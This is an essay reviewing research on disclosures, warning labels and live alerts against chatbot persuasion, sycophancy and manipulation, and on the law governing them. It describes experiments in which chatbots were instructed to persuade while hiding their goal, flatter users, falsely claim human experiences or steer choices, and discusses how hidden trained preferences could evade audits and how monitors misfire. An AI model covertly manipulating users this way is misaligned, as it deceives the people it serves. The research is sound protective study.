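*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that later studies have found the replicant effect in chats, online dating and email, and raises the question of whether some social groups suffer more from it than others. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that the effect seldom arises unprompted in personal messages, because readers seldom think of AI. But Molnar told Dolan that some university teachers have become overzealous and see AI in writing that may be entirely human. He pointed to lawsuits against colleges over students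 who had failed or faced expulsion because of suspected AI use.

People who accuse others of using AI to write may not know how often they are wrong. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* suggests that most people have never rigorously tested whether they can recognise AI writing, so nothing corrects their false confidence. A teacher who suspects an honest student may never get proof either way.

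In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones, who ran the Turing tests with Bergen, advises people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human. Given his results, that is sensible advice about strangers in general, but it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to doubt. A reader who can't tell people from machines but suspects one message in five will wrongly suspect one human writer in five.

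## Warnings and disclosures given before a conversation

A notice before the conversation could spare people much of this guesswork. European law and the laws of a growing number of American states require identity disclosure, which tells people that they are dealing with an AI. In recent experiments on political persuasion, however, disclosing the AI's intent reduced its influence far more than disclosing its identity.

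### Persuasion knowledge

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright offered a reason why such notices might work. Their persuasion knowledge model holds that people learn from experience how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to them and prompts scrutiny, but doesn't always lead them to refuse. For example, a tailor's compliment is pleasant until the customer notices that it came just before the price. The customer may then look for flaws in what the tailor says, or buy the suit anyway because it fits.

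Persuasion knowledge applies more easily than suspicion in Levine's theory to an assistant that steers people with true statements, because people can use it without considering whether the assistant is lying. It also suggests when a notice will fail. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites research on sponsored Facebook posts to argue that disclosure changes people's responses when it reveals a purpose they didn't know about, and has little effect when the purpose is already obvious.

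### An AI label and a statement of intent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The researchers took the 60 policies from an earlier experiment, choosing ones on which an AI had been especially persuasive. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the model to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

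One group saw no notice. A second spent at least ten seconds on a card that identified the chatbot as an AI, and a banner repeated this during the chat. A third group also read on their card that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", which position it would argue for, and that it had been told not to admit this. Their card quoted some of the instructions.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy | Felt deceived (1–7) | Openly disagreed in the chat |
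|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 1.78 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 1.74 | 7.5% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 2.02 | 15.5% |

The AI label made no detectable difference, but a study can miss a difference if it has too few participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat the label as equivalent to no label if it changed the shift by less than 3.7 points in either direction. The test ruled out both a decrease and an increase of that size or larger (p = 0.002).

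A limit of 3.7 points is fairly generous, at 29% of the shift without a label, but the estimate was more precise than the test required. After adjustment for people's initial attitudes, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to +2.1. The label therefore probably removed no more than about a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

The most likely reason is that people already knew they were talking with an AI. In the group that saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI chatbot, and 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. The result doesn't show that labels are useless when people are mistaken about whether they are talking with an AI, as the volunteers in the week-long WhatsApp experiment were.

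Intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw it reported silently arguing against the chatbot more, found the conversation more manipulative and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but they weren't reliably angrier. This looks more like the scrutiny that Friestad and Wright described than resentment at being pushed. However, the researchers measured most of these reactions after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that scrutiny caused the smaller shift.

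The other groups had some idea of the purpose. They knew a campaign was contacting them, and people who saw no notice rated their awareness of the persuasion at an average of about 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Intent disclosure raised this by about 0.6. It seems a firm statement can matter even to people who already half suspect the truth. Alternatively, the order to conceal the goal may have been what bothered them. The card revealed the goal, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

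### A general warning about AI

A notice may not need to be that specific. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that contained nothing about the upcoming conversation. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It added that they sometimes make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

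The two experiments had 3,208 American participants. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against the participant's initial view, but for people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose at random which side it argued. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which answer the AI would try to make them accept.

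Pooling the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the AI's influence by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. That estimate may be less certain than the interval implies, because the percentage depends on how one combines the results. When they pooled the results in points instead, warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. That quarter isn't a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The warning clearly helped in the first experiment. In the second, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

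Naming the direction of persuasion in the warning had no detectable additional effect. The reduction was 3.5 points with the direction and 3.2 without it. This makes sense if people could tell from the AI's first message which side it was on. But the comparison wasn't very precise. Judging from the reported test, the more specific warning could have been about three points better or worse than the general one, a difference nearly as large as the general warning's whole effect.

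Participants also rated their trust in generative AI before and after the conversation. The warning lowered trust by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely given the data. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. That is encouraging, but every AI in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether warned people would still accept good advice. The experiments on training address that question more directly.

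People who have just read about manipulation may also be reluctant to admit that an AI changed their minds, which would make both disclosures look more effective than they were. Orchinik and Rand partly guarded against this in their first experiment, where one of the five outcome questions asked participants how to direct a donation between two charities, but they don't report the result of that question separately.

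### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Many people ask chatbots about their own lives, and the AI may do harm by flattering them and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Earlier experiments found that a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone they knew.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The model had instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat, which took one of three forms:

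- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same statement, with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit labels slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was and how inclined they felt to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither explicit label reliably changed how right people thought they had been or whether they intended to apologise or make amends. The labels also did not change how understood and cared for people felt.

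Ibrahim and colleagues describe a gap between how people see the AI and how much it influences them, but the gap looks less sharp in their own figures. The explicit labels lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below some of the effects on trust. The researchers decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For this outcome, the intervals under the explicit labels reached about 0.2, so a modest benefit is still possible.

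The size of that benefit is also hard to compare with the political results. Every participant talked with the same sycophantic model, so the experiment didn't measure how much influence there was to remove. If flattery had raised people's sense of being right by 0.3 standard deviations, for example, a reduction of 0.09 would have removed 30% of its influence, which might seem promising. But the labels didn't measurably increase people's willingness to make amends, a much weaker result than either political experiment produced. The estimated effect of the most severe label was −0.01.

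### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can explain why their results differ. The subject may matter, since an opinion about zoning law is probably less tied to someone's self-image than an opinion about a quarrel with a friend. But a political subject evidently isn't enough to make warnings work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels also failed to stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

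The persuasion knowledge model suggests instead that the wording explains the difference. The political warnings mentioned people who instruct an AI to persuade, whereas the sycophancy labels described something closer to a flaw and mentioned nobody who wanted anything from the user. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test a label that gave a motive, such as one explaining that flattery keeps customers coming back.

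However, warning people about a motive isn't always enough. Most of Salvi's book shoppers still chose a sponsored book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels, though they had little reason to resist. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned honest mistakes as well as motives, so we can't credit its success to the motive alone.

The most convincing explanation is that people want to agree with a sycophantic chatbot. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the AI mostly argued against what people already thought, so the warning gave them a reason to keep their opinion, whereas a warning about sycophancy gives people a reason to doubt an opinion they would like to keep. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that flattery between people influences behaviour even when its targets know it is insincere.

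A simpler problem is that a label can make people discount a flattering chatbot's agreement, but it can't supply the challenge that a more honest adviser would have offered. Someone who completely ignores a political chatbot keeps their original view, and the experiment counts that as protection. If they completely ignore a flattering chatbot, they also keep their original view, but that view may have been that a quarrel was all their friend's fault. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how right they were only after the chat, so the data can't show how many were already convinced they were right.

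Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned policies at random and found no evidence that people's prior support for a policy changed the effect of intent disclosure on anger or counterarguing. They did not test whether prior support changed the effect on attitude change, so their results don't necessarily count against this explanation.

A better test would use one political subject and vary whether the chatbot argues for or against each person's existing view, and whether the notice describes a motive ("a campaign has instructed this chatbot to persuade you") or a flaw ("this chatbot often gives one-sided answers"). If the wish to agree matters most, neither notice should reduce the chatbot's influence when it takes the person's side. If wording matters most, the notice about motive should reduce that influence whichever side the chatbot takes. A control group would see no notice, so that its members'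 shift in opinion could be used for comparison.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that their labels were too general for people to feel the warning applied to them. This is plausible for flattery, since people readily believe that others fall for it. But Orchinik and Rand's equally general warning worked.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. A July 2026 amendment gave the makers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but didn't delay the duty to inform chatbot users. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

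The law makes an exception to disclosure when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the system is an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, interpret this narrowly. There must be almost no doubt, and a provider can't rely on the exception if its users include people who find it less obvious, such as children. A chatbot for professional programmers may qualify, but one for a customer helpdesk doesn't. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough as disclosure, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". Systems must also disclose that they are AI when asked, which none of the models in Gressel's tests did.

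Most users of an ordinary chatbot will learn nothing new from the notice, judging by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence. The rule is more useful against impersonation, where people don't know what they are dealing with. It is less suited to the Commission's other aims of preventing overreliance on AI and helping people judge how far to trust it.

Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot's operator to disclose the goals it has given the chatbot. The guidelines come closest in recommending that AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts disclose whom they are acting for. That can reveal a motive, but a shopper who knows that an agent works for a furniture shop still doesn't know that it has instructions to sell last year's sofas. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but require advertisements to name their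 sponsors and explain how they use any personal data for targeting.

In the United States, the rules on "companion" chatbots come from the states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that laws are in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and that nine more will take effect in 2027. All 12 laws require some form of disclosure that the user is talking with an AI. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, while several other states forbid this only with minors.

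The laws differ most in how often they require reminders. The table follows MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), which predates Hawaii's law.

| States | Reminders for adults | Reminders for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None at set intervals | Every three hours |

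California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. New York requires one at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours if the conversation continues. Under New York's rule, someone who talks with a companion chatbot for two hours every evening would see one notice a day and no reminders during the conversation.

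### Reminding people that a companion isn't human

The argument for reminders is that people can know a companion is an AI and still start treating it as a person. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes Bores, a New York legislator, who argues that interrupting users with a reminder can stop feelings and attachment from building up.

Some indirect evidence supports him. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that using a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health and relationships over 21 days. But people who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. If reminders made companions seem less human, they might reduce such effects. However, the researchers didn't control how human the chatbot seemed to each person,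 and an effect on a relationship isn't necessarily bad. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a 2025 study of companion users, found that people who disclosed more to their chatbots had lower well-being. It recommends making explicit that a chatbot isn't a person and has no feelings. That precaution is reasonable, but the link could also arise because unhappy people confide more.

In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against requiring chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius warns against assuming that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Both researchers worry that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. They don't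 reject reminders altogether, and Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

The experiments with AI labels support the claim that reminders may be ineffective. Ibrahim's "not human" banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation, yet it didn't reliably change how understood or cared for people felt. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the AI label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. Kleinert's students felt less close to a partner they thought was an AI than to one they thought was human, but companion users usually already know they are talking to an AI.

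Both chats were short, and neither chatbot was a companion that someone had confided in for months. A reminder might hurt a companion user more, or might make them stop and reconsider in a way that a banner over a political chat doesn't. So neither the claim that reminders cause harm nor the claim that they prevent it has been tested. A trial could randomly assign regular companion users to reminders or none for several months and measure loneliness and dependence. Until someone runs one, it would be unwise to rely on a notice every three hours as a serious safeguard.

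New York has since passed a law on how chatbots behave. The law, which the governor signed on 28 October, restricts twelve kinds of companion feature for users under 18, including flattery and simulated emotions (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). This is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, which is that developers improve the models themselves, for instance by having them ask questions before taking the user's side.

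### When people stop noticing

Participants in these experiments saw a disclosure once, and the survey made them stay on the page. Ordinary users may see the same notice every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect its effect to weaken with repetition, and the European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a familiar message.

Even with a ten-second wait, only 79% of participants remembered the intent disclosure at the end of the survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr use this figure to estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who took it in. If only 30% of users took in such a notice at home, and it had no effect on the rest, the average reduction would be about 2.6 points, leaving roughly four fifths of the chatbot's influence.

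People habituate to notices partly through repetition, and partly because a notice that appears on every chatbot can't help them decide which one to doubt. Intent disclosures would differ between chatbots, so they could keep informing people who read them, but only if most chatbots had nothing alarming to disclose or companies described their aims precisely enough for users to see the difference.

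That suggests keeping strong warnings for conversations where someone has a stake in the answer. The Commission's guidelines partly take this approach. They say a single clear notice is usually enough, but periodic reminders are expected where users are more likely to be misled or become attached, such as with financial advice and AI companions. None of these experiments followed people over weeks of repeated notices, so nobody yet knows how quickly an intent disclosure would lose its effect.

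### When the disclosure is false

An intent disclosure also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. A criminal who uses AI to befriend victims won't disclose their intent. A lawful business might describe its aim as "helping you find the right loan" and leave out that the chatbot favours the loans with the highest fees. Because of the truth-default, users would tend to believe the disclosure too, so a reassuring but false one could leave them less suspicious than no disclosure.

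Honest operators would also lose goodwill. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable after reading the chatbot's real instructions, and they supported stronger penalties for organisations that used them. The AI label alone had no such effect. Few operators are likely to disclose persuasive aims voluntarily, because they would lose influence and goodwill that they could keep by lying, unless somebody caught them.

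Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor could catch a crude lie by comparing the published instructions with the ones the chatbot receives. But a company can also train a preference into a model without writing it in the instructions. It could then publish the full instructions truthfully and still hide its aim. The auditor would also have to test the chatbot's behaviour, for example by asking it about hundreds of loans and checking which ones it recommends.

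A chatbot could also persuade users to discount an accurate disclosure. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the model had no information about which notice each participant had seen, so it couldn't prepare a reply. A company could instruct its own chatbot to dismiss the notice as a legal formality or cite it as evidence of openness. Salvi's shopping assistants sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, so a notice may do little better than halve the influence of a chatbot that is free to respond to it.

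## Alerts and friction during a conversation

Unlike a notice shown before a conversation, an alert beside a suspicious reply could point users to the specific reply they should doubt. It would supply one of Levine's triggers, a warning from a third party, when the user needs it. In two 2026 experiments with chatbots that were steering people, such alerts made people follow the chatbot less. The harder problem is detecting which replies are manipulative.

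### Labelling each reply

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface called DISARM, which adds labels to an ordinary chat window. The user sees nothing unusual for the first three replies. Then a notice appears in the middle of the screen with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and a label for the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). After a short tutorial, each manipulative reply has a small tag under it showing the kind of pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and shows the name of the tactic beside it, with an explanation of how it may be working on the reader and the hidden incentive it may serve.

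A summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label, also gives the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the incentives behind those tactics, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done. An earlier version kept a detailed list of every tactic permanently on screen, but the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot, an adapted version of Shen's manipulative agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, always had a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Without DISARM, people's belief in the claim it was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100. With DISARM, it rose by 3.3 points, 78% less and only just distinguishable from no change.

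That is a bigger reduction than any of the advance warnings achieved, but there was also more influence to remove, because Smith and colleagues had picked the topics on which Shen's participants shifted most. They also tested the whole interface at once, so everyone who saw the tags had also read a blunt warning halfway through the conversation, and that warning alone might have caused much of the reduction. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the alerts prompted some early resistance, the chatbot would have eased the pressure, whereas a real manipulator might try harder.

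People who saw the alerts rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 out of 7) and were less inclined to think the chatbot had good intentions (3.51 against 5.02). Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages these users sent and found that only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, about 28% argued with what it had said, and 40.5% showed no resistance. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted more towards its view, though people who are easy to persuade would probably do both anyway.

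Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups between the start and the end of the study. Smith and colleagues took the second measurement after telling all participants that the chatbot had manipulated them, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the alerts. On one of the four questions, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, trust fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had seen the alerts. This hints that alerts about one chatbot may make people warier of others. The experiment can't show whether participants would also have rejected good advice, because none of them talked with an honest chatbot.

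### Where the tags came from

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan in which it chose at most one tactic and one incentive. DISARM's interface took its labels from that plan and did not detect anything itself. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to measure the value of the alerts separately from the accuracy of a detector. Outside a laboratory, a manipulative chatbot's operator is unlikely to share the plan.

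They had also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same replies. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the researchers was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49.

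The disagreement between the researchers seems to me the more serious obstacle.

If two people who study manipulation often disagree about whether a reply contains it, a classifier has no consistent labels to learn from. "You deserve better than the cheap option" could be flattery or kindness, depending on why the chatbot wrote it. The plan resolved such cases because it recorded the reply's purpose. Levine's research on human lies similarly shows that a speaker's motive is far better evidence than anything in their manner. A company or auditor who can read a chatbot's instructions is therefore better placed to issue alerts than a browser extension that has access only to the conversation.

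### A watchdog that reads only the conversation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, which generates alerts from the text alone. An animated dog beside the chat barks when a separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies a reply as manipulative. The user then sees the suspected type of manipulation and a question to think about, but no advice on what to choose.

Researchers randomly assigned 150 Americans to five groups of 30. Everyone used GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. The model had instructions to manipulate them at ten fixed points, for example by flattering them, claiming to remember a human experience or praising one brand over another. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

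| Group | Followed the steered recommendation | Manipulative replies flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable alerts reduced compliance reliably (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Because the sample was so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points, judging by the reported spread of scores.

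The results don't establish that simple alerts work better than the alternatives. The difference between the two kinds of live alert could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The briefings' effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.073), so a larger experiment might well find that briefings help.

Most of the steered decisions were about whether to accept a suggestion, so someone who refused every suggestion would have looked protected. The hotel decision is more convincing because participants had to choose between two real hotels. GPT-4o praised the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the group without help (15 people) chose it, compared with 13% (four people) of those who got dismissable alerts.

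### Resisting without noticing

In every group, the median participant flagged none of the manipulative replies, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Live alerts didn't increase flagging. People may have seen no point in flagging a reply that had already triggered an alert, but that doesn't explain why people with dismissable alerts reported no more manipulation afterwards than people with no help. They had seen about 13 alerts each, but when asked how present manipulation had been, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 3.1, compared with 3.5 for people with no help.

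An alert may make people reconsider a decision without convincing them that anyone is manipulating them. Someone who stops to compare two hotels will see that one is cheaper and better rated, without having to work out why the chatbot recommended the other. This fits Levine's idea that it takes less to make people suspicious than to make them conclude they are being deceived.

A less flattering explanation is that people took each bark as a hint to say no, and so deferred to the dog instead of the original adviser. A researcher could test this by making the dog bark at good recommendations. People who were checking for themselves would still accept most of them, while people who were obeying the dog would not.

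People can also notice something odd and follow the advice anyway. Participants flagged false claims of human experience more than any other kind of manipulation (14% of the time), but they still accepted 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims. That may be sensible, since a chatbot that falsely claims to have visited a bakery can still recommend a good one.

### Clues in the answer itself

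A chatbot's answers can also contain reasons for doubt, even without a separate monitor. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

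In the table, a hit is the rejection of a wrong answer, and a false alarm is the rejection of a right one.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | +0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | +0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | +0.79 |

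Discernment (d′) starts below zero because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mostly made people readier to accept whatever Theta told them. Sources raised d′ by about half a point and hardly changed response bias (c), the result one would want from any of these tools. But people with sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

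Participants opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The links were real and mostly accurate, so opening one could be informative, and 45 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. Others said that links alone made an answer more credible. An assistant with a hidden objective could exploit this by linking to pages that favour its sponsor, since most users won't open them.

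Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations, which fits Levine's proposal that poor coherence triggers suspicion. But the contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubtful. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions, which would help readers who might miss them in long answers.

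An AI can also help reduce overreliance by saying in the first person that it is unsure or by criticizing its own answer, according to a Microsoft review of about 50 papers (2024). Commercial pressure may work against this. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes overconfidence partly to training models to give the answers people prefer, since people prefer answers that sound certain. It also cites a study in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. Moderate hedging could therefore make a misleading answer more persuasive.

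### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a recommendation, for example by making them commit to their own answer first. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that it reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need it least. The study recruited 200 people online, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

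*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises the trade-off in the 2021 results, where the methods that best reduced overreliance often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has little reason to add these methods.

Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing makes automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people judged arguments better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained what was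 wrong.

The replies that AI Watchdog required were a weak form of cognitive forcing, because participants wrote them after reading the chatbot's recommendation and could type anything. A stronger version would ask people to choose a hotel before the chatbot recommended one. People can do this when they are able to compare prices and ratings themselves, but they often ask a chatbot because they do not already have an answer.

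Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim may therefore help more than a pause that gives the user nothing to check.

### Whether a machine can be the judge

AI Watchdog's classifier performed well by the standards of lie detection. In the group with dismissable alerts, it caught about 87% of the scripted manipulations and raised a false alarm on about 23% of the other replies. That is a d′ of about 1.9, against about 0.2 for people judging lies. But the manipulations were fairly blatant, and the classifier's definitions closely matched the instructions GPT-4o was following. Two human coders also agreed well about the manipulations (kappa = 0.78), unlike the researchers who labelled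 the subtler replies in the DISARM study.

The false alarms would matter much more in ordinary use. More than a third of the replies in the experiment were manipulative by design. If only one reply in a hundred were manipulative, the same classifier would flag about 23 of every hundred replies, and only about one flag in 27 would be correct, so most users would probably switch it off.

The choice of model matters too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried nine and chose Llama. Five of the others caught every scripted manipulation, which Llama did not, but they each raised between 11 and 54 false alarms in 90 replies, while Llama raised five. A perfect detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell manipulative replies from harmless ones.

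Language models can be more likely than people to judge human messages honest. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people called 59% to 64% of messages honest, while the models called 67% to 99% honest, depending on the prompt and the model. When nobody asked about honesty, GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception, so it behaved much like a person in the truth-default state.

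Newer models vary widely in how often they classify reviews as truthful. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) tested eight models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Models that reason step by step classified 59% of the reviews as truthful on average, and other models 71%, but the figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and only 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3 did best when the prompt mentioned deception, correctly classifying 74% of the real reviews and 75% of the fakes, a d′ of about 1.3. The reviews came from a dataset published in 2011, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

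The same model can also switch between a lie bias and a truth bias. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) describes experiments by Markowitz and Levine in which AI judges watched or listened to people. In one experiment they recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, while for statements about friends they had a truth bias. They caught so many lies in the first case because they called most speakers liars. Their d′, which measures how well they told lies from truths, was about 0.21, almost the same as that of Bond and DePaulo's average human judge.

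Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether expert knowledge helps models detect deception. They gave four models the principles of seven theories of deception and collected 39,200 judgements of 700 statements. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as for people, and letting the models consult the theories' main publications did not change it. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% depending on the theory, but the share of statements judged honest ranged from 32% to 88% and was highest with truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked evidence, but gave them no new evidence.

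A monitor's instructions may therefore affect how often it raises the alarm more than how well it distinguishes honest replies from deceptive ones. But these experiments used human lies, and a monitor for chatbots could have better evidence. It could check claims against outside sources, for example by looking up the price of the hotel. According to Levine's theory, people should use this kind of evidence too, but Markowitz and Levine point out that their task didn't allow it.

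### Whether people accept an accusation

An accurate monitor helps only if people act on its warnings. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 2,040 people each to judge one written statement about someone's weekend plans. The participants knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. Without the algorithm, only 19% accused the writer. In a group where everyone saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time, 30% did.

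Others could buy the algorithm's verdict for five pence, and just under a third tried to. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of buyers made an accusation, compared with 40% of people who had received it without asking. People who asked for the verdict but didn't get it accused only slightly more often than people who hadn't asked, so the buyers weren't clearly more accusatory by nature. People may therefore closely follow a monitor they install themselves but ignore more than half the warnings from one their employer or browser imposes.

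Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied how much people adjust an AI's verdicts about whether statements are lies. Their 373 participants read statements about events such as car accidents, along with the verdict of a fictional AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They then rated each statement themselves on a scale from lie to truth. On average, they moved "lie" verdicts 19 points out of 100 towards truth, but moved "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards lie.

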